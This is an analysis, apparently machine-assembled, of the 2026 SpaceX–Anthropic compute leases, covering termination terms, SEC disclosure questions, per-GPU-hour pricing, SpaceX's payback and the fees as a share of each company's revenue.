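Anthropic has also signed real leases, which last much longer. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, TeraWulf, a data center company, is to provide about 401 megawatts under a twenty-year lease, with delivery from late 2027 to 2028. That site will be somewhat bigger than Colossus 1, but Anthropic has to wait more than a year for the first of that capacity.

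The Colossus 1 contract is closer to a lease than its name suggests. An ordinary cloud customer shares a building with many others and doesn't know or care which chips it is using. Anthropic has the whole site, so SpaceX can't move Anthropic's work to other chips there. But SpaceX still runs the building and can end the arrangement on short notice, which few commercial landlords can do.

### What SpaceX added in June

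SpaceX amended its S-1 on 1 June to add the number of GPUs, about 325,000 across both sites, and a minimum term. Either party could still give 90 days' notice, but only "after the initial three-month period". According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX kept both additions in the final prospectus of 12 June, the day it went public.

The minimum term roughly doubled how long each side could count on the other. Cape Fear Advisors date the signing to 3 May. Under the 20 May wording, a party that gave notice right after signing could have left by the beginning of August. With the three-month minimum, the earliest date for notice was 3 August, which would have ended the agreements around 1 November.

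SpaceX also wrote in June that the arrangement let it earn money from "a portion" of its compute while "still permitting reallocation of that capacity" to its own projects. SpaceX probably meant only that it could give notice and then use the chips itself, not that it could take them back at any time, because the sentence comes shortly after the termination clause and begins with "This structure".

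### Musk's "180 day lease"

On 28 May, between the two filings, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He was replying to someone who had called the deal a three-year agreement, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*. Musk described the deal as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that he had told Anthropic SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very tight.

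*How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026) treats the six-month remark by Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, as a probable misstatement to investors, because SpaceX had told them that Anthropic would pay through May 2029. A possible defense is that Musk was describing what SpaceX agreed to provide, not what Anthropic agreed to pay, but the article objects that this is "not usually what 'lease' means". It also questions why anyone would lock in only one side when either could leave with three months' notice. The timing made the remark worse, because Musk wrote it during SpaceX's quiet period, when securities law limits what a company can say about itself outside its prospectus.

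*Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026), by contrast, argues that Musk did not contradict the S-1, because SpaceX had disclosed the 90-day exit there. It argues that he only made the caveat on the three-year figure more explicit.

This second reading is closer to the filings. The agreements end in May 2029 if nobody cancels, but they had to last only about 180 days. The three-month minimum and the 90-day notice add up to almost exactly Musk's number of 180 days, which runs from 3 May to 30 October.

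Musk was still wrong about when the notice period ran. He placed the 90 days' notice after the 180 days, which would have bound both sides for about nine months, but the 1 June filing gives about six. He probably counted the notice period twice.

Musk was also imprecise about what happens next. Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, quotes posts of 1 June in which Musk said the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end. Under the terms SpaceX filed, the agreements continue without renewal at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 unless one side gives notice. In practice the effect can be much the same, because either company can threaten to leave unless it gets a new price.

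The better complaint against SpaceX is that its S-1 disclosed the 90-day exit on 20 May but not the minimum term. Investors first heard of a minimum from a post on X, and SpaceX added it to the prospectus four days later. The omission made the deal look less secure than it was, so it seems more like carelessness than an attempt to mislead. But Malik notes that skeptics had already complained that they couldn't estimate the deal's revenue without knowing how long it would last.

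### Why SpaceX did not have to file the contracts

The day after Musk's post, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement". A company selling shares must normally attach its important contracts to its registration statement, where anyone can read them. The rule, Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, except for four types, including those on which the business is "substantially dependent".

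Nothing suggests that the post prompted the question. The review had begun in April, before the Anthropic deal existed, and was unusually thorough. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) counts 56 comments in the SEC's first letter, sent on 24 April, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 listings.

SpaceX probably disclosed the price because the SEC had asked about the deal. In the same letter of 29 May, the SEC staff noted revisions that SpaceX had made "in response to prior comment 3", including the disclosure of the $1.25 billion monthly price.

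SpaceX answered through its lawyers on 1 June, the day it amended the S-1. Cape Fear Advisors quote the reply, which the SEC released in July. SpaceX argued that renting out compute was part of its ordinary business, and that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic, for two reasons:

- If the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because frontier AI compute was scarce, or SpaceX would use it for its own models.
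- Either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

The claim about other customers is the stronger of the two. It gained support on 5 June, four days after the reply, when SpaceX signed an agreement with Google for $920 million a month. If other buyers will pay a similar price for the same chips, SpaceX can soon replace any income it loses from Anthropic.

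The exit clause is weak evidence that SpaceX doesn't depend on Anthropic. A company depends on a customer if it would be in trouble without that customer's money, and the risk is greater when the customer can leave quickly. Anthropic's fees, at $15 billion a year, equal about 80% of SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

SpaceX also told the SEC that it had negotiated for a termination clause partly for the flexibility. This agrees with Musk's statement that the short term was SpaceX's idea. But both accounts come from SpaceX's side, and an easy exit was also useful to Anthropic because it had much larger deals due to deliver in 2027.

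SpaceX can leave its contract with Anthropic without paying anything, though it would lose Anthropic's fees. It accepted a costlier exit in its deal with Cursor, a company that makes coding software. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute and took an option to buy the company. According to the June filing, if SpaceX dropped the option, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion under the compute agreement.

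SpaceX went public on 12 June without filing the Anthropic contracts. The SEC did not delay the share sale over the issue, but its staff's letters are not a ruling that SpaceX was right.

### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

The companies rewrote the deal over the summer and fall. In late September, Reuters reported that Anthropic's confidential prospectus put its SpaceX agreements at up to $84.5 billion, almost twice the total from June. Anthropic's public S-1 of 26 October raised that figure to $120.5 billion.

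In the passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic wrote that between May and October it had "entered into and amended several agreements with SpaceX.AI LLC", Musk's AI unit. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which was expected in December. The agreements now have two non-cancelable periods, one ending in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. Once an agreement's period ends, either party can cancel it with 90 days' written notice.

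The $84.5 billion figure probably reflects one stage in this growth. The confidential draft it comes from may have been weeks old when a reporter saw it, so it doesn't show what the companies had agreed by late September. The draft suggests that they expanded the deal at least twice, once before Anthropic wrote it and once after.

The first expansion appears to have taken effect by the summer, based on SpaceX's accounts. In the third quarter SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from a customer it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That averages about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June rate of $1.25 billion and the December rate, and is consistent with SpaceX adding capacity in steps.

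SpaceX's investors could not have learned the new terms from SpaceX. By the end of October, no SpaceX filing since the prospectus had named Anthropic. The company had filed ten current reports, the notices companies use for major events, and only one announced a new material agreement, for its merger with Cursor. Cape Fear Advisors was wrong when it wrote in July that any important change to the contract would have to appear in a SpaceX filing.

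The probable reason is that the rule on current reports has the same exemption as the rule on exhibits. A company doesn't have to announce an agreement made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends substantially on that agreement. SpaceX argued in June that its Anthropic contracts were exempt on these grounds, and it could argue the same about the amendments.

SpaceX described its compute contracts in general terms. In August, it wrote that customers could give notice after an initial period of "generally, a number of months". That description fits both the three months in the June prospectus and the longer periods in Anthropic's S-1. In October, it described such contracts as "typically three years", with the same 90-day exit. An investor who read only these filings would have had no reason to think the minimum term had changed.

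### Does the contract still end in May 2029?

In its S-1 Anthropic described terms "extending into 2029" and didn't name a month. The total offers a clue, because the payments don't reach $120.5 billion by May 2029:

- December 2026 through May 2029 is 30 months. At $3.1 billion, that makes $93 billion.
- The third quarter of 2026 adds $5 billion, if Customer B is Anthropic.
- October and November add between $3.4 billion and $6.2 billion, depending on how quickly the fee rose from its third-quarter average to the full rate.
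- May and June 2026, at the reduced fee, add at most $2.5 billion.

This comes to between $101 billion and $107 billion, which is $14 billion to $19 billion short. At the full rate, Anthropic would need another four and a half to six months to spend the rest, so the payments would end between mid-October and early December 2029. Cape Fear Advisors did a similar calculation without the third-quarter figure and got a wider range, from late July to early December.

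The companies may have moved the end date from May to the fall of 2029, or they may have kept the May date and set the maximum above the expected payments to leave room for extra capacity. The phrase "up to" is consistent with either. The two agreements could also have different end dates, since they have different non-cancelable periods.

### How much of the money is firm?

The headline totals are the most Anthropic could pay. It must pay only the fees due up to the earliest date it could leave. SpaceX can't be sure of receiving more than that, because it can't stop Anthropic from giving notice.

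In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) wondered whether the commitments AI companies announce are minimum payments or upper limits. The SpaceX deal has an upper limit and a much smaller minimum payment.

When SpaceX went public on 12 June, the agreements could end no earlier than around the end of October. Anthropic was committed to paying the full fee for July through October, or $5 billion, plus a reduced fee of at most $1.25 billion for the rest of June. Its total commitment was therefore $5 billion to $6.25 billion, about an eighth of what the agreements might eventually bring in. Cape Fear Advisors' July article gives $3.8 billion, which is too low for the terms in force by then because it uses the 20 May wording, under which either side could have given notice on the day of signing.

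The October terms need an assumption, because the public figures don't show how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the two agreements. Suppose each accounts for half, or $1.55 billion. Counting from 1 October:

- October and November come to $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion, as before.
- Under the agreement with the January date, notice at the beginning of the month would end the fees around 1 April, and notice at the end of the month around 1 May. Four or five months from December cost $6.2 billion to $7.8 billion.
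- Under the agreement with the March date, the fees would stop between the end of May and the end of June. Six or seven months cost $9.3 billion to $10.9 billion.

The firm sum is then about $19 billion to $25 billion. If nearly all the capacity falls under one of the agreements, it could be as low as $16 billion or as high as $28 billion. All of these figures are at least two and a half times the June figure. If the capacity is split evenly, the firm sum is about a fifth of what Anthropic may still pay, so both the total and the firm share of it have grown.

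The commitment will shrink again soon, when both non-cancelable periods are over. Each side will then be bound only for the next 90 days, or about $9.3 billion at the full rate. That 90-day commitment rolls forward each month until either side gives notice or the companies amend the terms again.

Anthropic's other figures don't help separate firm from optional payments to SpaceX. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the roughly $895.4 billion of commitments in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) depends on conditions or is subject to termination rights. That portion presumably includes the SpaceX agreements.

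The $213.8 billion probably doesn't include the SpaceX fees, or at least not all of them. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that total by the end of September 2027, but if it stays with SpaceX, it will pay SpaceX at least $9 billion between the earliest exit dates and the end of that month. Anthropic may have left the SpaceX contract out of this group because neither side can use its right to terminate yet, or it may have excluded the optional SpaceX fees from its totals.

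There is some evidence that Anthropic considers the deal short-term. It reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the third quarter without naming the supplier, which almost equals the $5.03 billion SpaceX received from Customer B. Cape Fear Advisors point out the match but don't claim that the two amounts are the same money. Anthropic could have had other short-term suppliers, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

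### The first exits, in 2027

The November filings did not change the main terms. Anthropic's 2 November amendment has the same January and March dates, and its 10 November amendment has the same $120.5 billion maximum. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers rose by $5.5 billion between the two filings, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Musk's 23 November remark about another 10 gigawatts concerned possible future business and did not change the existing contracts.

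Anthropic has a financial reason to leave eventually, because short-term compute costs it more than its multi-year contracts do. It plans to replace the short-term compute with long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX agreements first, because they cost more per month than anything else Anthropic names and are the only ones that either party can end on 90 days' notice. The inference is reasonable, although a high monthly cost doesn't show that each chip is expensive, since Anthropic is renting a lot of them.

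Most of the replacement capacity will arrive too late for an exit on the earliest possible date. Anthropic expects the first gigawatt of an order of AMD chips in the first half of 2027 and the TeraWulf site from late 2027. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements falls due after September 2027, which suggests that most of the capacity it pays for will also arrive after that.

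SpaceX does not have to wait for any of this. If it gave notice in January and March, Anthropic would lose the first part of the capacity by about April or May and the rest by June. Both companies have the same contractual right to leave, but through most of 2027 SpaceX could replace a customer more easily than Anthropic could replace hundreds of thousands of working GPUs.

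## Is $1.25 billion a month a high price?

Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in June, Anthropic agreed to pay about $5.27 an hour for each GPU. That was probably somewhat above the market price that spring, but nobody else had 325,000 chips to rent out. A month later Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip, probably for newer hardware. The price was very good for SpaceX, because the rent, if it keeps coming, will cover the full cost of the chips and buildings in about a year and a half.

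### The price per GPU-hour

Companies that rent out chips quote prices per GPU-hour, the cost of using one chip for one hour. An average month has 730 hours, so the calculation is:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27

卜 rounds the price to $5 per GPU-hour. Dividing the monthly fee by the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 gives $7.78 per GPU-hour, which is almost 50% too high because the fee also pays for chips at Colossus 2.

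The average covers chips that differ widely in computing power. Colossus 1 has 200,000 H100s and H200s, and the other 125,000 GPUs in the deal are probably all Blackwells. Tom Brown said that Anthropic would add GB200 capacity at Colossus 2 during June, according to The Deep Dive. The 125,000 figure is the same whether Colossus 1 has 220,000 chips or 230,000, because a lower count there means more Blackwells at Colossus 2. Measured by computing power, Anthropic was renting about 517,000 H100-equivalents at $3.31 an hour each.

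### Market rents in 2026

GPUs have no single market price. IntuitionLabs found the H100 listed at prices from $1.49 an hour on small clouds to $12.29 on the largest. Large customers negotiate privately, so the most useful figures come from surveys and indexes of actual deals.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. For newer chips, the venture capitalist Tunguz cited the Ornn Compute Price Index, which by late April listed the H200 at $3.15 an hour and the B200 at $4.95, more than double the B200's price six weeks earlier.

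The B200 is a Blackwell chip, but Anthropic rents Blackwells in GB200 systems, which connect 72 of them closely enough to run very large models. These systems cost more to rent. One provider lists them at $9.08 an hour per chip, and CoreWeave, a large neocloud, lists them at $10.50.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price for the H100 in October 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 on 28 November, and Parekh gives $6.53 for the H200. The table applies these prices to Anthropic's probable mix of chips.

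| Chip | Number | Spring, B200 price | Spring, GB200 list price | October–November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.74 |
| H200 | 50,000 | $3.15 | $3.15 | $6.53 |
| Blackwell | 125,000 | $4.95 | $9.08 to $10.50 | $9.52 |
| Weighted average | 325,000 | $3.47 | $5.06 to $5.61 | $5.93 |

Anthropic paid 52% more than the first average, but its $5.27 falls within the range of GB200 list prices. Those list prices are for the right hardware, but large customers rarely pay them. In October, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, 29% more than the price in actual deals. If the same gap applied to GB200s in the spring, their average price in actual deals would be $4.28 to $4.70, and Anthropic would have paid 12% to 23% more than that. This is the best estimate of the premium, but it is rough because it applies the H100 discount from the fall to GB200s in the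 spring.

By November, the June price looked cheap because the market average had risen to $5.93. That average may be too low, since the H100 and H200 prices come from different indexes and are suspiciously far apart. A three-year contract at $5.27 would have looked like a good deal for the customer, but neither company was committed for nearly that long.

Rents had begun to fall by then, but the fall was small compared with the earlier rise. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks before. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports on 4 December that Ornn's B200 price was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier.

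### What SpaceX charges its other customers

Google's contract is the most direct comparison. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month. Google gets about 110,000 GPUs, so it pays $11.46 per GPU-hour.

Part of the difference comes from the chips. Google's are probably all Blackwells, each of which does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100. If so, Google pays about $4.52 per H100-equivalent, still 36% more than Anthropic.

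If Anthropic had paid the same price as Google for its 125,000 Blackwells, they would have cost $1.05 billion of the $1.25 billion a month. That would leave $1.40 an hour for each older chip, well below even the low point of October 2025. Anthropic therefore almost certainly got a better deal than Google. It signed about a month earlier, while Blackwell rents were still climbing, and took three times as many chips, including many old ones.

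SpaceX's contract with the startup Reflection AI doesn't help much in judging the price, because its capacity is estimated from the fee of $150 million a month. The estimate is 140 megawatts at Google's price or 250 at Anthropic's.

SemiAnalysis reported in late November that SpaceX had cut its hourly price for small clusters of Blackwells from $15 or more per chip to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google were paying. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* gives the details. At $10 an hour for each Blackwell, the June fee leaves $2.31 an hour for each older chip, almost exactly the H100 price in March. This breakdown is plausible, but the companies had changed their agreements by November and may have changed the prices too.

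The same SemiAnalysis report said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, the number installed at Colossus 1. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Anthropic was paying only $2.31 an hour, so it may have decided not to renew because the price would have gone up. At $5, an H200 is also worse value than a Blackwell at $10 to $12, which costs $4 to $4.70 per H100-equivalent.

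### What pushed the price up and down

Scarcity did the most to raise the price. By March, SemiAnalysis found that H100s, H200s and B200s were almost impossible to rent for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers were competing to rent B200s on Amazon's cloud at $14 an hour. The index prices in the table were therefore for small amounts of capacity, and Anthropic could not have rented 325,000 chips at those prices.

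SpaceX could also deliver within weeks, at a time when Anthropic was already rationing Claude.

The short commitment probably also raised the price. SemiAnalysis says AI developers usually rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts for four or five years. The owner can borrow against such a contract and doesn't have to worry about finding another tenant. Anthropic rented about half a gigawatt but could leave after six months. 卜 calculates that the Anthropic deal brings in $25 billion a year per gigawatt. A reader commenting on the analysis pointed out that neoclouds like CoreWeave earn less than $10 billion, and suggested that they had signed their contracts earlier, at lower prices.

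But Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short contract. If so, Anthropic was not paying for the freedom to leave, and it could even have asked for a discount for the risk of losing the chips. Short contracts may have high prices mainly because companies sign them when they are desperate.

The size of the order pushed the price down. Until November, SpaceX charged small customers 25% to 50% more for Blackwells than it charged Anthropic and Google. The average price per chip was also lower because more than 60% of the chips were older H100s and H200s. SpaceX had few other uses for Colossus 1, which lowered the price further, but Anthropic's need for chips kept the price far above the running costs.

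### Early guesses at the value

The early estimates look less foolish as prices per GPU-hour. They assumed that the deal covered only Colossus 1, as the companies had announced:

| Estimate | Per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| New Street Research, in Fortune | $3 billion to $4 billion | $1.56 to $2.08 |
| Mirae Asset Securities | $5 billion to $6 billion | $2.59 to $3.11 |
| Disclosed price, both sites | $15 billion | $5.27 |

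New Street's estimate, the source of the $4 billion in Fortune's headline, amounts to pricing every chip at the previous winter's H100 rents. It leaves out the spring rise in rents and the higher value of the newer chips. Mirae Asset's estimate was much closer. At spring prices, with the Blackwells priced at B200 rents, 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 would cost $5.3 billion a year.

Mirae Asset's estimate may therefore have been right for the site it was pricing. The remaining $9.7 billion would pay for about 105,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, at $10.50 an hour each. That rate is near the bottom of the range SemiAnalysis later reported for SpaceX's large customers. Most of the gap between the guesses and the disclosed price thus came from Colossus 2.

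### What SpaceX earns from the rent

SpaceX does not publish the costs of the capacity it rents to Anthropic, so an estimate needs several assumptions:

- **Capacity:** Epoch AI's 340 megawatts for Colossus 1, plus 196 megawatts for 95,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, for a total of 536.
- **Capital cost:** $38 million per megawatt, Epoch AI's figure, or $20.4 billion. About $13.9 billion is for servers and networking, and $6.5 billion is for buildings and power equipment.
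- **Depreciation:** the servers lose their value evenly over five years, and everything else over 20.
- **Electricity:** the chips run at full power all year, cooling and losses add 40%, and each megawatt-hour costs $80.
- **Staff:** 500 people at $200,000 each.
- **Repairs, insurance and network connections:** 2% of the capital cost a year.

Only the first two come from outside estimates. The others are round numbers, but most of them hardly affect the result.

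| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rent | 15.0 |
| Electricity | −0.5 |
| Staff | −0.1 |
| Repairs, insurance and network | −0.4 |
| Cash left over | 14.0 |
| Depreciation | −3.1 |
| Operating profit | 10.9 |

At $14 billion a year, SpaceX would recover $20.4 billion in about 17 months. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than a month. If the servers last three years instead of five, the annual profit falls to $9 billion. Charging 10% a year for the money invested in the sites would reduce it by another $2 billion.

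Colossus 1's share of the running costs in the table, about $0.65 billion, is in line with the other early estimate that Chkaiban, the New Street analyst, gave Roytburg. He expected more than $2.5 billion of cash profit on $3 billion to $4 billion of revenue, which leaves at most $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion for costs.

The capital cost matters much more. 卜 uses $29 billion per gigawatt, a figure from the investment firm ARK, which would reduce the total to $15.5 billion and the payback to 13 months. An operating profit of $10.9 billion on $20.4 billion of capital is 53% a year, far above the annual returns in the teens that SemiAnalysis gives for neoclouds with long contracts. The SemiAnalysis figure covers the whole life of a project, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap.

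But the neoclouds have firmer contracts. When SpaceX went public, Anthropic was committed to paying only $5 billion to $6.25 billion, less than a third of the estimated capital cost. If Anthropic had left after six months at the full fee and new tenants had paid half as much, SpaceX would still have recovered that cost in about two and a half years, a good result for chips expected to last five.

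The calculation also counts the whole cost of Colossus 1 against the rental, though SpaceX would have owned the site even without Anthropic. The decision in May to rent it out gained SpaceX $14 billion a year, minus what the chips would have been worth to Grok or another customer.

### Can the payback be under a month?

PitchBook, a financial data company that Morningstar owns, claims that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in less than a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The claim is based on the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX gave for its first two Colossus 2 clusters in the March draft and later deleted. At that price, one month's rent would pay for 463 megawatts.

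The $2.7 million almost certainly leaves out the chips. SpaceX compared it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million, which is close to the roughly $12 million of Epoch AI's $38 million that pays for the building, land and utility works. The benchmark must therefore cover construction without computers, and the comparison only makes sense if SpaceX's figure covers the same things.

Chip prices also suggest that $2.7 million per megawatt is too low. A megawatt can run about 480 Blackwells, so that would leave $5,600 for each chip and its share of the building. 中财网 reports that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months by renting it out at $8.92 an hour, which implies a cost of almost $59,000.

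SpaceX's accounts rule out the low figure of $2.7 million per megawatt as a total cost. According to figures in Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, the company spent $20.4 billion on AI infrastructure from January 2025 to March 2026. At that rate, the money would have bought 7.6 gigawatts, but in June SpaceX reported about 1 gigawatt, some of it built before 2025.

PitchBook's numbers are inconsistent even if the low cost figure is right. PitchBook says the payback would be 2.2 months at double the cost, which implies 1.1 months at the low figure, not "under a month". For the 536 megawatts Anthropic probably rents, the low figure gives a cost of $1.45 billion and a payback of about five weeks, before running costs.

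If SpaceX really built its data centers for $2.7 million per megawatt, excluding chips, the buildings paid for themselves very quickly. Using that figure instead of Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt for construction would lower the total capital cost to about $15.4 billion. The payback would still take 13 months, because the chips make up most of the cost.

### The fee as a share of Anthropic's revenue

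Anthropic was growing so fast that the same fee looks crushing or manageable depending on the quarter:

| Period | Anthropic's monthly revenue | SpaceX's monthly fee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.58 billion | $1.25 billion, if already in force | 79% |
| Second quarter | $3.85 billion | $1.25 billion, at the full rate | 32% |
| Third quarter | $5.65 billion | $1.68 billion, if Customer B is Anthropic | 30% |
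| December, if revenue stays at its third-quarter level | $5.65 billion | $3.1 billion | 55% |
| December, if revenue keeps growing at its third-quarter rate | $8.29 billion | $3.1 billion | 37% |

Readers of the S-1 could have roughly estimated the second line in May. Drecksler, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion or more for that quarter, so the full fee would be about a third of sales. The actual figure was slightly higher. By early June, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), compared with a fee of $15 billion a year.

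The full fee is a third of Anthropic's revenue, which is a lot to pay one supplier. It would have equaled two-thirds of the company's compute bill for the second quarter. To cover it from subscriptions alone, Anthropic would need 12.5 million people paying $100 a month.

The capacity could still be worth the price if it let Anthropic keep customers it would otherwise have lost. Revenue rose by $1.8 billion a month between the second and third quarters, and payments to SpaceX averaged slightly less than that in the third quarter. But Anthropic also added other capacity and had to pay for staff and research, so the comparison can't show that the deal was profitable.

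Falling prices for Claude make the fee harder to earn back. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices and GPU rents have moved in opposite directions this year. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% after late August, while B200 rents rose 48%. Anthropic would have to sell about twice as many tokens from each chip to cover a fixed rent as easily as before, and almost three times as many if the rent followed the market. More efficient models can make up some of the difference, and probably explain part of the price cuts.

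Anthropic's bill will rise to $3.1 billion a month in December, but the companies have not said how many GPUs that covers, so the price per chip is unknown. If the original chips still cost $1.25 billion a month and the new ones are Blackwells at $10 to $12 an hour each, the other $1.85 billion would rent roughly 210,000 to 250,000 Blackwells.

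## How much of SpaceX's business now rests on renting out compute?

SpaceX earned between 35% and 48% of its revenue from renting out compute in the third quarter of 2026. The share will probably pass half in December, when Anthropic expects to start paying the full $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX had almost no income from this before May. The rent helped SpaceX make its first profit as a public company, but most of the rent comes from one customer that can leave in 2027.

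### How a neocloud makes money

A neocloud buys AI chips, puts them in a building with enough power and cooling, and rents them out. It pays for nearly everything at the start and earns the money back over several years. In the meantime, better chips or an oversupply of data centers may push rents down, but the neocloud's loan payments don't fall with them.

In an example with invented numbers, a company spends $60,000 on a chip and its share of the building. It borrows $48,000 at 10% interest and repays it over four years, which costs about $15,000 a year. Power, staff and repairs cost another $4,000 a year. If the chip earns $5 an hour for 90% of the year, the company takes in about $39,000 and has $20,000 left after paying its bills. At $2.43 an hour it has nothing left, and below that it can't pay the lender.

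Data center owners usually protect themselves against falling rents with long contracts, which move that risk to the customer. SpaceX's contracts give it much less protection, because Anthropic can leave on short notice from 2027. But rents have been so high this year that SpaceX should recover the cost of the chips in the original deal in about a year and a half.

SpaceX also has other income, which Musk has emphasized. "Debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies whose only business is AI data centers, he wrote on X (quoted by Stanciuc). He expects most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨, 2026). Musk is describing his competitors, but his basic point is right, because a neocloud that loses its main tenant may go bankrupt, while SpaceX would still have income from Starlink.

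### The customers after Anthropic

Musk was reluctant to enter this business at first, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. He didn't stay reluctant for long. By late May he was writing on X that SpaceX was discussing similar deals with other companies, Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reports. Four more contracts followed:

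| Customer | Signed or announced | Fee | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 June | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | June | $150 million a month | July 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| Not named | July | $6.7 billion in total | Six months |
| Not named | Early September | $1.11 billion a month | From 1 December 2026 |

Google's fee over 33 months comes to $30.4 billion, close to the total of about $30 billion in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The $38.7 billion in The Straits Times' headline is presumably in Singapore dollars. According to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, Google paid a reduced fee while SpaceX installed the chips, and could cancel if they weren't ready by 30 September. It doesn't seem to have canceled, since reports in late October and November still list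 it as a paying customer. Google later has the same 90-day exit as Anthropic.

Google called its deal with SpaceX "bridge capacity" for its business AI service, Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web. Bridge capacity is compute that a company rents until its own data centers are ready. Anthropic also plans to replace its short-term compute with long-term capacity, so SpaceX's two largest known tenants may both see renting from it as temporary.

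Reflection AI's contract is much smaller. Constantin puts its total value at $6.3 billion, which covers 42 months of payments from July 2026 through December 2029. Some of that money flows back to Nvidia, which has invested in Reflection and also makes the chips.

The two unnamed customers are harder to identify. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, announced the September contract at a Goldman Sachs conference without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) mentions speculation about OpenAI, but OpenAI now looks unlikely. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Musk said on 18 November that SpaceX's outlook assumes no compute sales to the company.

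A better guess is Anthropic itself. Its maximum payments to SpaceX rose by $36 billion between the confidential draft of its prospectus and the public version. A fee of $1.11 billion a month from December would add up to $36 billion by August 2029, close to the probable end of Anthropic's agreements. Anthropic also expects to receive the last of its capacity in December. Neither company has confirmed this, but if it is right, adding the $1.11 billion a month to Anthropic's payments would count it twice.

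The July contract may be with the Pentagon. *SpaceX再签AI算力大单* (李, 2026) reports that some analysts think so, and Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a Wall Street Journal report from that month about talks between SpaceX and the Pentagon. Spread evenly, $6.7 billion over six months is about $1.1 billion a month. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show too little revenue for another customer to have paid that much all quarter, so the payments must have started late or risen slowly, unless this contract is also with Anthropic.

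SpaceX was also looking for more tenants. The Information reports that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, another of the largest buyers of compute.

### Results since the share sale

SpaceX has reported two quarters since it went public on 12 June. The accounts call Anthropic "Customer B", if Bloomberg's source is right.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
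| Revenue | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |
| AI segment | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Starlink and other connectivity | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Rockets and other space business | $0.96 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Customer B | $1.52 billion (19.5%) | $5.03 billion (34.5%) |
| Operating result | −$0.14 billion | $2.79 billion |
| Net result | −$0.54 billion | $4.4 billion |

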